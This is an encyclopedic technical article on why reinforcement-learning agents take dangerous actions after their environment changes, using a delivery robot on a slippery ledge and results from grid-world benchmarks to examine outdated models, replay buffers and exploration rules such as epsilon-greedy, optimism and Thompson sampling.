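# Safety risks of exploration by a deployed agent after its environment has changed

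## What a deployed agent knows, and what a change in its environment does to that knowledge

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and takes an action. Reinforcement learning trains such agents by trial and error. Designers attach a numerical reward to outcomes, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Much of this learning happens before the agent is deployed, often in a simulator. Once deployed, the agent acts on what it has learned, which is reliable only while its surroundings stay roughly the same. They often change, as when traffic shifts, parts wear or floors get wet. The agent then has to keep acting while it finds out what is different, and some of the actions that would help it do so are dangerous.

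### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Act as You Learn*, write it as $(S, A, p, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states the agent can be in, and $A$ the set of actions open to it. The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $r(s, a)$ is a number that scores taking that action there. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks rewards that come later: at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The agent's aim is the largest expected total of discounted rewards. ("Markov" means that the current state and action fix the odds of what comes next, whatever happened earlier.)

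Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination along a ledge or by a detour with no drop beside it. Its total reward for the trip, without discounting, is 10 if it arrives by the ledge, 4 if it takes the detour, and −100 if it falls off the ledge, which ends the trip. Crossing the ledge takes five steps, each with a 1% chance of falling. Then someone spills a liquid on the ledge, which raises the chance to 10% per step, and nobody tells the robot.

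The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "at the fork, take the ledge." In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes it as a function that assigns each action a probability in each state. Value measures what is good in the long run, whereas reward measures what is good immediately (Vanderbilt University lecture slides, 2019). A step along the ledge brings no reward in itself but has value because of where it leads. The environment model is the robot's estimate of what each action leads to, and with what probability. The 1% figure is part of this model. Some agents have no such model, only a policy or a table of values.

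An agent exploits when it takes the action it rates best given what it knows, and explores when it takes an action partly to learn from the result. A commuter who drives the usual road is exploiting, while one who tries a side street to see whether it is quicker is exploring and may arrive late.

An agent's policy and its model of the environment can go out of date separately, and they take different amounts of work to update. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (Pettet, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a city that positions its ambulances by a learned policy and then has unexpected congestion. The policy still produces positions instantly, but they are based on the old traffic, and retraining it takes longer than the dispatchers can wait. A planner that searches through possible futures with a model can use the new road conditions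 as soon as someone adds them to the model, but it needs computing time for every decision.

### When the environment changes

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the non-stationary Markov decision process by adding a time index to the transition and reward functions, written $p_t(s' \mid s, a)$ and $r_t(s, a, s')$. This is formally equivalent to including time in the state. The addition is trivial in a simulator, where the agent can replay the same period repeatedly, but far from trivial for an agent that goes through events once, because it cannot explore time as it explores space. The robot can try another corridor, but it cannot skip ahead to next Tuesday or return to the morning before the spill to collect more data.

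Fixing $p_t$ and $r_t$ at one moment gives an ordinary, unchanging decision process, which Lecarpentier and Rachelson call a snapshot. An environment model is at best a snapshot, and the robot's model dates from before the spill.

They assume that the environment drifts slowly, with a known limit on its speed. Luo and colleagues assume sudden jumps, because a decent model already includes everyday variation, such as the way city traffic changes through the day. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, counting something as a shift only if it changes the process behind the agent's experience. Obstacles that move one square at every step under a fixed rule produce a new scene each time, but the process stays the same. Replacing that rule with random moves or two-square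 moves is a shift.

"Distribution shift" is the general name for a difference between the conditions an agent learned under and those it now acts in. Wibowo and colleagues split one step of interaction into five components, any of which can change alone:

- the distribution of starting states, $p(s_0)$
- the observation mechanism, $p(o \mid s)$, which turns the true state into what the agent sees
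- the implementation of the policy, $\pi(a \mid s, o)$
- the transition dynamics, $p(s' \mid s, a)$
- the reward mechanism, $p(r \mid s, a, s')$

The timing of a change is separate from its kind. The environment can change between training and deployment, during operation, or both. A robot that trained in a dry building and then works in a wet one faces the same kind of change as a robot that encounters a spill during operation, but at a different time.

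The spill changes the transition dynamics, so the same action in the same place now has different effects. This makes the robot's environment model wrong at that spot. The policy becomes wrong only if a different action is now better. A spill on the ledge can make both the model and the policy wrong, while a spill in a corridor the robot never uses makes only the model wrong.

In other cases the environment works as before, but the agent meets situations it has never seen. The robot may start its rounds on a new floor (a change in starting states), or someone may knock its camera askew (a change in the observation mechanism). On the new floor, what the agent learned is still true, but neither its model nor its policy covers the situations there. This is a problem because a policy that is a trained network still returns an action.

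The camera case is worse because an unfamiliar situation can look familiar. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and whose camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability only 0.3, and its camera is mirrored, so it still sees "left" 70% of the time. The agent can't tell from the images that anything is wrong until it moves and the picture shifts in the wrong direction. The transition estimates in its model are still right, but the agent applies them, and chooses its actions, as if it were somewhere else.

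Finally, what counts as good or safe can change. Suppose the building's managers start storing drums of solvent under the ledge. A fall is as likely as before, so the agent's model is still correct. But a fall would now do more harm, so a policy tuned to the old level of harm is outdated. An agent that plans with its model can replan once someone tells it how harmful a fall has become, while an agent with only a policy has to relearn. Neither agent could discover the change by studying how slippery the ledge is.

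(Changes in implementation belong mostly to the agent's own machinery. If engineers compress a network to lower numerical precision, the same learned parameters can yield different actions in an environment that has not changed at all.)

How well an agent copes depends a good deal on which component changes. Wibowo and colleagues tested all five in a 30×30 grid where an agent had to reach a target. They trained three standard learning algorithms for 250 episodes, then changed one component and continued training for 150 more. When the obstacles began to move, the success rate of the algorithm DQN fell from 0.96 just before the change to an average of 0.80 after it, and that of PPO fell from 0.73 to 0.46. When the agent's field of view was shifted by one square instead, DQN dropped to 0.44, while PPO averaged 0.76, slightly higher than before the change but still below PPO in an unchanged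 grid. There were only five runs per condition and they varied widely, so small differences in the rankings deserve little weight, but the reversal between DQN and PPO is not small. An agent's success after a change in how its environment behaves is therefore no evidence that it will cope with a change in what it observes.

Some agents are not retrained after deployment and adapt only through their context, the record of recent actions, results and instructions that a fixed network reads before each decision. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey these systems and find that the same distinctions apply. If the rewards switch, the agent has to reinterpret the feedback in its record. If the transitions drift, the record of which action led to which outcome becomes wrong. A longer record is usually better evidence in an unchanging task, but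 after a change it may keep the agent adapted to the old conditions. They add that old evidence can become useful again. Once someone mops the ledge, 1% is the right figure again, and an agent that discarded its old data has to relearn it.

### Uncertainty, experiments and confident mistakes

Even a robot with a perfect model could not predict whether its next step on the ledge would end in a fall. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the environment and more observation does not remove it. Uncertainty about whether the chance of a fall is 1% or 10% is epistemic. It comes from a lack of data, and enough data would resolve it.

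Luo and colleagues estimate both with a Bayesian neural network, which holds a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. They draw $N$ sets of weights and have each predict the outcome of an action $a$ in a state $s$, as a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. Where the means disagree, data are short, so their spread measures epistemic uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{Var}_E(s,a) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mu_i - \bar{\mu}\right)^2$$

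The average of the predicted variances $\sigma_i^2$, taken over many states and actions to smooth it, measures aleatoric uncertainty.

An estimate of this kind is only as current as its data. If the robot has crossed the dry ledge a thousand times, its predictions for the ledge agree closely and its epistemic uncertainty there is close to zero. The spill should raise that uncertainty, but it doesn't by itself, because every recorded crossing was dry. Luo and colleagues point out more generally that an agent that keeps its old model in a new environment also keeps its old uncertainty estimates, which are inaccurate there.

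Two robots can step onto the same wet ledge for different reasons. One is exploring. It has a wide range of estimates for the chance of a fall, and it steps out partly to narrow that range. The other is making a confident mistake by exploiting outdated knowledge. Its model rates the ledge as the best option, and its calculation gives no weight to learning anything. An onlooker could not tell the robots apart, the penalty for a fall is 100 for both, and they collect the same data if they get across. But a ban on experiments would hold back only the exploring robot, because the other, by its own calculations, is not experimenting and has no reason to hesitate. Many accidents after a change are confident mistakes, and measures that only restrain exploration do not prevent them.

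### Two test grids

Much of the experimental work on planning after a change uses two small grid worlds from Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments. One of them, *Frozen Lake*, is a 4×4 board with the start in the top left corner, the goal in the bottom right and four holes in the ice. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It gets a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and falling into a hole ends the episode. Because the ice is slippery, the agent moves in the intended direction only with probability $p$, and slips in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability $(1-p)/2$. At $p = 3/4$, for example, an agent trying to move up does so with probability 3/4, and slips left or right with probability 1/8 each.

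Changing $p$ makes the ice more or less slippery and affects only the transition dynamics. Pettet and colleagues measure the size of the change by adding up the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities of each outcome. If $p$ drops from 1 to 1/3, the probability of reaching the intended square falls by 2/3 and the probability of reaching each square on either side rises by 1/3, so the total is 4/3. The largest possible total is 2, which occurs when none of the old outcomes can still happen.

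Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* is larger, with 4 rows and 12 columns. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, and the ten squares between them are cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. The shortest route follows the edge, while a higher route takes more steps but keeps a single slip from sending the agent off the cliff, much like the robot's ledge and detour. The agent never slips in the standard version, so researchers who study change switch slipping on or build their own slippery version, again with a probability $p$ of moving as intended. Neither grid has losses that outlast the episode, unlike most places where a robot might work.

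Papers set up these environments differently, so their scores aren't comparable. Luo and colleagues start both grids at $p = 0.7$, change $p$ to values between 0.4 and 1, and penalize the agent for falling into a hole. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for building changing environments, starts cliff walking with no slipping and lowers $p$ to 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 after the first decision. Its agent can slip backwards as well as sideways and receives a reward of 100 at the goal.

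Keplinger and colleagues also distinguish the change itself from what the agent is told about it. An agent on the frozen lake may be told that the ice has changed but not the new value of $p$. It may be told the new $p$ but have no time to train a new policy, or it may be told nothing. Luo and colleagues tell their agent that a change has occurred but not what the new value is, and Pettet and colleagues design their method for an agent with an updated simulator. Both agents know more than the robot, which has to discover the spill before it can plan around it.

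## How an outdated policy or model chooses harmful actions

Before the spill, the robot gets across the ledge with probability $0.99^5$, or about 95%. The ledge is then worth 0.951 × 10 − 0.049 × 100, or about 4.6, which is more than the 4 for the detour. After the spill, the chance of getting across is $0.9^5$, or about 59%, and the ledge is worth about −35. The robot still takes the ledge, because its policy is "at the fork, take the ledge" and the fork looks the same as it did before the spill. A robot that plans with its model also takes the ledge, because the model still contains the old 1% failure rate, so the robot still values the ledge at about 4.6.

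Both robots cause harm before they do any exploring. Keplinger and colleagues measure this kind of loss as the old policy's regret, which is what the best policy for the new environment would earn there minus what the old policy earns there. For the robot, that is 4 − (−35), or 39 per trip.

Most of that regret comes from the penalty for falling. The ledge stops being the better route once the chance of a fall passes about 1.12% per step, so a barely noticeable change can make the policy wrong. At 1.2%, though, the ledge is worth about 3.6, and the robot loses only 0.4 per trip. Even the spill is a fairly small shift, with absolute changes in probability that add up to 0.18 out of a possible 2. If the penalty for a fall were 10 instead of 100, the robot would lose only about 2 per trip after the same spill.

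Trained policies fail in much the same way. Keplinger and colleagues trained a neural network on the cliff grid with no slipping, so walking beside the edge was safe. They then made the ground slippery without retraining the network. Its average score was −287 when it moved as intended 80% of the time, −1,018 at 60% and −1,743 at 40%. The last score corresponds to roughly fifteen falls in a 200-step episode.

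The damage also doesn't always grow in proportion to the change. In another of their tests, an agent had to hold a pendulum upright. The learning algorithm DDPG scored −148 with the original pendulum, −197 when it was 50% heavier and −677 when it was twice as heavy. PPO started from almost the same score and fell only to −321. Testing the DDPG policy on the 50% heavier pendulum would have given little warning of the drop at double the weight.

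Many deployed agents can't correct such mistakes at all. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual practice as "train-then-fix", in which engineers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance has declined. This worked for AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go, because the rules of Go don't change. It works less well for an agent whose own actions change its surroundings. When a ride-hailing system sends a driver across town, for example, it changes which matches it can make next. Engineers still have reasons to freeze a policy. Those at the ride-hailing company Lyft, quoted by Behdin and colleagues, deployed a system that keeps learning and found that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult."

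### Why the estimate corrects itself slowly

An agent that keeps learning will eventually adjust to the spill, but its old data slow the adjustment. Suppose the robot's 1% estimate comes from 10,000 recorded steps on the dry ledge, with 100 falls. It now takes 100 steps on the wet ledge and falls 10 times. If it pools all its data, the new estimate is 110 falls in 10,100 steps, or about 1.09%. By that estimate, the ledge is worth about 4.1, so the robot still prefers it to the detour.

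The estimate passes 1.12% only after about 130 wet steps and about 13 falls. This assumes that somebody repairs the robot each time, or that a fleet shares one model. A robot with only 100 old steps and one fall would switch much sooner, because one fall in its first ten wet steps would raise its estimate to 1.8%. The more experience the robot has of the dry ledge, the more accidents it takes to raise the estimate.

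Many learning algorithms pool data through a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which they keep drawing training examples. This makes good use of scarce data, but after the environment changes, the agent keeps training on transitions from the old one. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Space-sampled Value Decay* that old information also survives in the network's weights, and that the agent's estimates for places it doesn't visit may be too high or too low.

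Störck and colleagues illustrate the problem with Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. As training went on, they reduced the engine's power. DQN, which learns from a replay buffer, came to drastically overestimate the value of positions near the goal. They suspect the cause is bootstrapping, in which the algorithm calculates each value from its own estimates of later values, so errors can build up.

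Some common refinements, such as prioritized replay, make matters worse. Prioritized replay draws most often on the transitions that the agent predicted worst, because the agent usually learns the most from these. But Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* that once the agent's estimates have started to fit the new environment, the transitions it predicts worst are often the ones from before the change. The algorithm therefore replays these outdated transitions more often.

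They tested this on a simulated running robot by changing the friction and the joint damping (how strongly the joints resist movement) halfway through training. With prioritized replay, the average reward after the halfway point was 11,835 with no change, 10,267 with a mild change and 5,204 with a large one. Their own method, which prioritizes the old experience that the change has affected least, scored 9,856 with the large change. Because the robot and the change were the same, well over half of the drop in reward under prioritized replay came from the choice of what to replay.

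A smaller buffer would discard old data sooner, but most of those data are still correct. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) describe this dilemma in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, which studies agents that learn a neural-network model of their environment. Outdated samples in a large buffer interfere with the new ones, but an agent with a small buffer forgets what it knew about places it hasn't visited recently. The researchers propose discarding only the oldest samples near each new observation. The robot would then replace its records of dry ledge crossings with wet ones and keep everything it knows about the corridors. However, their experiments changed only the rewards, and the method needs a reliable measure of which situations are near each other.

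PPO avoids the problem by learning only from recent experience. When Störck and colleagues tested it in six changing environments, it had the best average return in three but failed to learn one of the others at all.

Fast retraining can also make a policy worse. Keplinger and colleagues gave one version of their trained agent an updated model of the environment and 0.4 seconds to retrain before acting. On the cliff grid at 40%, this improved the score from −1,743 to −913. On the frozen lake, where the agent had trained at $p = 0.7$ and the ice then became slightly less slippery, the original policy reached the goal in 91% of episodes and the retrained one in 53%. The brief retraining probably damaged a policy that still worked well.

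### How much a wrong model can cost

A result called the simulation lemma limits how far a wrong model can mislead an agent about the value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. Let $V$ be the value of a policy in the true environment and $\hat{V}$ its value according to the model. Suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest summed absolute error in the model's transition probabilities for any state. Then

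$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\gamma\, \epsilon\, R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

A summed error of $\epsilon$ means that the model assigns at most $\epsilon/2$ of the probability to the wrong next states. Each such mistake can reduce the agent's return by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the most reward it could still collect. The same mistake can happen again at every later step, and the discounted sum of these repeats gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Errors therefore compound quickly for agents that plan far ahead. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model.

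Suppose the ice on the frozen lake becomes more slippery and $p$ drops from 0.7 to 0.4. The probability of moving as intended falls by 0.3 and the probability of each sideways slip rises by 0.15, so $\epsilon = 0.6$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the lemma limits the error to $27R_{\max}$. This bound is uninformative because it is larger than any possible error. Even an agent that received the highest reward at every step forever would collect a discounted total of only $10R_{\max}$.

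Part of the problem is the proof. Its step-by-step accounting adds another 0.6 of error at every step, and after four steps the total is 2.4, although the maximum is 2. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the predicted and true distributions still overlap. At least 70% of the overlap survives each step, so it shrinks towards zero without the error ever exceeding what is possible. This gives the smallest bound that holds in every case:

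$$|V - \hat{V}| \le R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}\right)$$

For the frozen lake, this bound is about $7.3R_{\max}$, still most of the possible range. Lobel and Parr construct an environment that reaches the bound, which proves that no smaller one is possible. In one model of this environment, an agent in a good state stays there and receives the full reward forever, while in the other it has an $\epsilon/2$ chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. An outdated model is therefore most misleading when it omits such a trap.

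Misjudging a policy's value causes harm when it leads the agent to choose the wrong policy, and the guarantee for that choice is even weaker than the one for the value estimate. The model can undervalue the best policy by up to the full bound and overvalue the policy it recommends by the same amount, so the agent can lose up to twice the bound. For the frozen lake, twice the bound is 14.6, which is again more than the maximum of 10.

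The original lemma can give a useful guarantee when the change is small. At $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it limits the error to $0.9R_{\max}$ out of a possible $10R_{\max}$. This fits the working hypothesis of Pettet and colleagues that good actions mostly stay good after a small change in the environment. They support it with a similar bound of their own, which they call "admittedly loose". But what counts as small depends on how far ahead the agent looks. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same $\epsilon$ allows an error of $99R_{\max}$ out of a possible $100R_{\max}$.

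### The same planner with the old model and the true one

An agent may still perform well even when a bound guarantees nothing about its performance. To estimate how much an outdated model actually reduces performance, one can give the same planner the old model and then the true one, and compare the scores. Luo and colleagues published an early comparison of this kind in January 2024.

Their planner was ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. At each decision it uses a model to simulate many possible futures, spends more of them on the actions that look promising, and then picks an action based on the results. It ran 30,000 simulations per decision with either model. The old model was an estimate of the environment at $p = 0.7$, and the true one had the exact new probabilities. The scores are average discounted rewards, with margins of error:

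| New $p$ | Cliff walking, old model | Cliff walking, true model | Frozen lake, old model | Frozen lake, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.518 ± 0.17 | 0.629 ± 0.11 | −0.892 ± 0.10 | −0.882 ± 0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.304 ± 0.20 | 0.332 ± 0.18 | −0.695 ± 0.16 | −0.695 ± 0.16 |
| 0.6 | −0.292 ± 0.20 | 0.342 ± 0.18 | −0.302 ± 0.21 | −0.497 ± 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.279 ± 0.20 | 0.464 ± 0.18 | −0.003 ± 0.22 | 0.491 ± 0.19 |
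| 0.9 | 0.561 ± 0.17 | 0.564 ± 0.17 | 0.392 ± 0.20 | 0.689 ± 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.947 ± 0.00 | 0.951 ± 0.00 | 0.988 ± 0.00 | 0.988 ± 0.00 |

The old model does the clearest damage in cliff walking when the ground becomes more slippery. At $p = 0.4$, the planner scores −0.518 with the old model and 0.629 with the true one, a gap far outside the margins of error. As with the ledge, a route that was safe enough at the old rate of slipping is no longer safe enough at the new one, and the planner finds a safer route once its model is right.

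On the frozen lake at $p = 0.4$, the planner does very badly with both the outdated model and the true one, so the outdated model can't be the main cause. A better score is possible, since a more cautious planner in the same study scored 0.401 with the true model. The planner probably fails because tree search usually judges an action by simulating random moves after it. On very slippery ice, random moves nearly always end in a hole, so good and bad actions look alike even when the model is correct.

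When slipping stops, at $p = 1.0$, the old model does almost no harm. The planner allows for slips that no longer happen, but it still reaches the goal. An outdated model can, however, do harm even when the environment has improved. At $p = 0.8$ the ice is less slippery than the old model assumes, yet the planner scores −0.003 with that model against 0.491 with the true one. The margins of these two scores nearly overlap, so this is weaker evidence than the cliff results.

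Luo and colleagues also tested a grid called the bridge, where every route passes near holes. On this grid, the gaps between the old and true models were all within the margins. At $p = 0.4$, the planner scored −0.707 with the old model and −0.697 with the true one. If every available action is about equally dangerous, knowing the exact danger doesn't help much.

The bridge result for $p = 0.7$ serves as a check, because nothing had changed there. The planner scored −0.082 with its estimated model and 0.030 with the exact one, so a gap of about 0.1 can appear without any change, through chance or ordinary estimation error. By that standard, only four gaps on the other two grids are convincing: cliff walking at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the frozen lake at 0.8.

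Later results from Keplinger and colleagues suggest that a correct model helps only if the planner has enough computing time to use it. They ran the same kind of search on both grids, with only 300 simulations per decision on the frozen lake and 1,000 on the cliff. The true model made little difference. At $p = 0.4$ on the cliff, the planner scored slightly worse with it (−1,768 ± 62) than with the old one (−1,594 ± 69). The two studies also set up the cliff grid differently, so the computing budget may not fully explain why their results differ.

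The same study shows that an outdated model can hurt performance more when the environment keeps changing. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns a point for every step the pole stays up. When the pole suddenly became ten times heavier, the planner scored 601 ± 48 with the old model and 634 ± 49 with the new one, not a clear difference. Keplinger and colleagues then added the pole's original weight to it after every step. With a model updated at each step, the planner kept the pole up for about 703 steps on average. With the original model it managed 149, by which time the pole was about 150 times its original weight.

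## How each way of exploring becomes more dangerous after the change

An agent with an outdated policy has to explore to find a better one, and it needs a rule for choosing what to try. The common rules were designed for environments that stay the same, and most rely on estimates, counts or beliefs that the agent formed before the change.

### Random trials

The simplest rule, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the best-rated action the rest of the time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that such rules "make no attempt to avoid" dangerous situations. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the agent always has four actions, one of them fatal. It picks the fatal one with probability 0.05/4, or 1.25% per step, so its chance of surviving 200 steps is $0.9875^{200}$, about 8%.

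Random trials don't use the old model, but the designers chose their rate, $\varepsilon$, based on what a random action could do in the old environment. In a corridor, a random turn wastes a second. If someone then opens a stairwell beside the corridor, the same turn can destroy the robot, but the robot still acts randomly at the old rate of 0.05. The outdated policy also determines where the random trials happen, so a robot that still rates the ledge best will make some of its random moves on the wet ledge.

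Designers often shrink $\varepsilon$ during training, so a deployed agent experiments very little. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) describes an agent that reverses this after a change. When its total reward per episode shifts enough, $\varepsilon$ returns to its maximum of 1, and every action is random at first. In the four-action example, an agent at $\varepsilon = 1$ has about a 6% chance of surviving ten steps.

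One study tested its method on a 9×9 grid whose goal jumped to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. Its agent relearned the route in 136 to 175 episodes after each of three jumps. An ordinary agent whose $\varepsilon$ had decayed took 256 episodes after the first jump and didn't settle on a route after the next two. But the agent lost only 1 point for entering a bad square and earned 100 for reaching the goal, so the results show how fast it can relearn when mistakes carry little penalty. The study measured episodes and steps, not harm.

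*Don't do it* (2022) proposes a safer variant of random exploration, in which the agent picks at random only among actions that a set of rules classes as safe. This helps after a change only if the rules are still right. For example, a rule that permits walking on the ledge whatever its condition would still permit it after the ledge becomes wet.

### Optimism

Optimistic rules add a bonus to the estimated value of each action, and the bonus is larger for actions the agent has tried less. A common choice is

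$$c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $N$ is the total number of choices so far, $n$ is the number of times the agent chose this action, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose the robot has been at the fork 10,020 times. It took the ledge 10,000 times, the detour 10 times, and a ramp that forklifts use 10 times. With $c = 1$, the bonus is about 0.03 for the ledge and 0.96 for each of the other two routes.

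The robot values the ledge at about 4.6, and a bonus of 0.03 means it treats that estimate as almost certain. Since the spill, the estimate has been off by about 40. The visits that shrank the bonus all took place while the ledge was dry, so the bonus is smallest where the robot's estimate is most wrong.

With its bonus, the detour scores 4.96 and beats the ledge at 4.63, so the rule sends the robot somewhere safe, but only by luck. If the ramp's ten trips averaged 3.8, its score with the bonus is 4.76. That also beats the ledge, so the robot will soon try the ramp too, even if forklift traffic has doubled since those trips. The bonus is the same whether the agent neglected a route by chance or because early trials went badly. Raising $c$ to cover an error of 40 doesn't help, because it also multiplies the ramp's bonus. At $c = 100$, the ledge gets a bonus of 3 and the ramp gets 96.

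R-max is a more extreme form of optimistic exploration, in which the agent assumes that any action it hasn't tried enough leads to the highest possible reward. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes such an agent in an unchanging grid world. Its second step happened to be safe, but its third left it stuck. A change adds to the danger because the agent still treats actions it has tried often enough as known, even if their effects are now different.

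*Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Parker and colleagues, 2026) addresses the overconfidence. Its method divides the bonus by the likelihood of the transition the agent has just observed, estimated from the agent's most recent experience. The bonus therefore grows when a transition is unlikely under the recent data. On the ledge, falls are now ten times as common as in the old data. The method's density ratio would give a fall a likelihood of about 0.1, which would raise the bonus for the ledge from 0.03 to 0.3.

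This corrects the overconfidence, but the larger bonus goes to the action that produced the surprise, so a fall adds to the incentive to try the ledge again. For the robot, the penalty of 100 easily outweighs this bonus. But the theory behind the method assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no single event can make the agent lose more than one step's reward.

Bui and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, including the frozen lake and a simulation built from the records of 40 Texas hospitals over 1,274 days of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each day the agent divided the arriving COVID-19 patients among the hospitals and lost a point for every patient beyond a hospital's capacity. On day 637 they changed the parameter that governs how the estimated number of COVID-19 patients carries over from day to day. After that, the agent with the adjusted bonus built up much less regret than the same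 agent with the ordinary bonus.

Lost reward is a harm in this test, since each point stands for a patient without a bed. But total regret doesn't separate overflow caused by experiments from overflow caused by outdated estimates. Bui and colleagues conclude that their method could save more people in practice, which goes further than a simulation of overflow can support. They also note that the method is only as good as its likelihood estimates.

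### Why optimism can fail even with fresh data

An agent could instead base its estimates and counts on only the latest $W$ steps. This works well in bandit problems, where each choice gives a reward but doesn't change the agent's state. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) shows that it can fail when actions also change the state.

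The example amounts to two rooms joined by a door, with two buttons in each room. In each room, one button opens the door and the other does nothing, but the buttons occasionally swap roles. An unlucky agent can press the wrong button almost every time. With $W = 400$, its record for the first room could show one button opening the door once in 101 presses and the other never opening it in 99. This record averages over both arrangements of the buttons and matches neither, so getting through the door seems to take about 100 presses, although one press of the right button would do it.

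Optimism does not correct this in the example. An optimistic agent assumes the most favourable environment that fits its data, but Cheung and colleagues prove that the rooms look far apart even in that environment. The agent may then pass up whatever is in the other room. Their remedy is to make the agent more optimistic by having it also consider environments somewhat outside the range that its data support. With a suitable margin, its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps.

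The proof by Cheung and colleagues assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. Under that assumption, an agent that guesses wrong loses only the time it takes to get back, so more optimism does little damage. But the robot at the bottom of the ledge can't get back. The analysis covers only regret, and the result gives no reason to think that extra optimism is safe where the agent can't leave some states.

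### Sampling from beliefs and looking for information

In Thompson sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. It draws an environment at random from this distribution, acts as if it were the real one, and updates the distribution based on what happens. When the agent is unsure, its draws and actions vary a lot.

After 10,000 steps on the dry ledge with 100 falls, the robot's beliefs about the chance of a fall centre on 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On each trip it draws a figure from these beliefs. About one time in eight, the figure is high enough to make the detour look better; otherwise the robot crosses the wet ledge. It will practically never draw the wet ledge's true figure of 10%, which is about 90 standard deviations away.

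An agent with narrow beliefs eventually revises them as it sees more data, but it can never revise a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the data, so a prior of zero stays at zero. Behdin and colleagues describe the same danger in deployed agents, which may assume that rare and very bad events are impossible.

Suppose the robot's designers allowed for sound wheels, with a 1% chance of a fall per step on the ledge, and worn wheels, with a 10% chance, but not for spills. After a few falls on the wet ledge, the robot assigns a probability near 1 to worn wheels. Mechanics replace the wheels, so the robot returns to its 1% estimate and goes back to the wet ledge. More falls before the repair would only have raised the probability it gave to worn wheels, because the falls fit that wrong explanation well.

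An agent that looks for information can do worse, because it chooses the trials it expects to learn most from. If the robot thinks its wheels are equally likely to be sound or worn, one step on the ledge gives it about 0.03 bits of information on average, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. A step on the detour gives it none, because it doesn't expect to fall there whether its wheels are sound or worn. So it heads for the ledge to test its wheels. If the designers had allowed only for sound wheels, the robot would expect to learn nothing from any trial, so it would never go to the ledge to investigate, though it would still cross it.

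Many agents use surprise as a rough substitute for information. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, built an early method of this kind for changing environments. Their agent predicts its next observation and reward, and earns extra reward when the predictions are wrong:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{obs}} + \beta\, r_{\text{rew}} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, r_{\text{task}}$$

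Here $r_{\text{obs}}$ and $r_{\text{rew}}$ measure the errors in the two predictions, and $r_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary reward. After the environment changes, the errors are largest in the parts that changed, so the agent goes there.

They tested the surprise reward in a world where the agent gains a point for each green item it collects and loses a point for each red one. When they swapped the colours of the items and the background, PPO failed to recover. With the surprise reward added at $\alpha = 0.85$ and $\beta = 0$, it adapted quickly. The study measured average reward, and no single event in this world lost the agent more than one point.

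With a weight of 0.85 on surprise and 0.15 on the task, a fall with a task penalty of 100 would reduce the robot's total reward by only 15, and any surprise during the fall would increase it. Steinparz and colleagues found that an agent does nothing but explore if $\alpha$ is too high, and explores little or not at all if it is too low. They advise keeping the two kinds of reward in roughly the same range, but no single range suits both ordinary steps and falls if one outcome is far worse than the rest.

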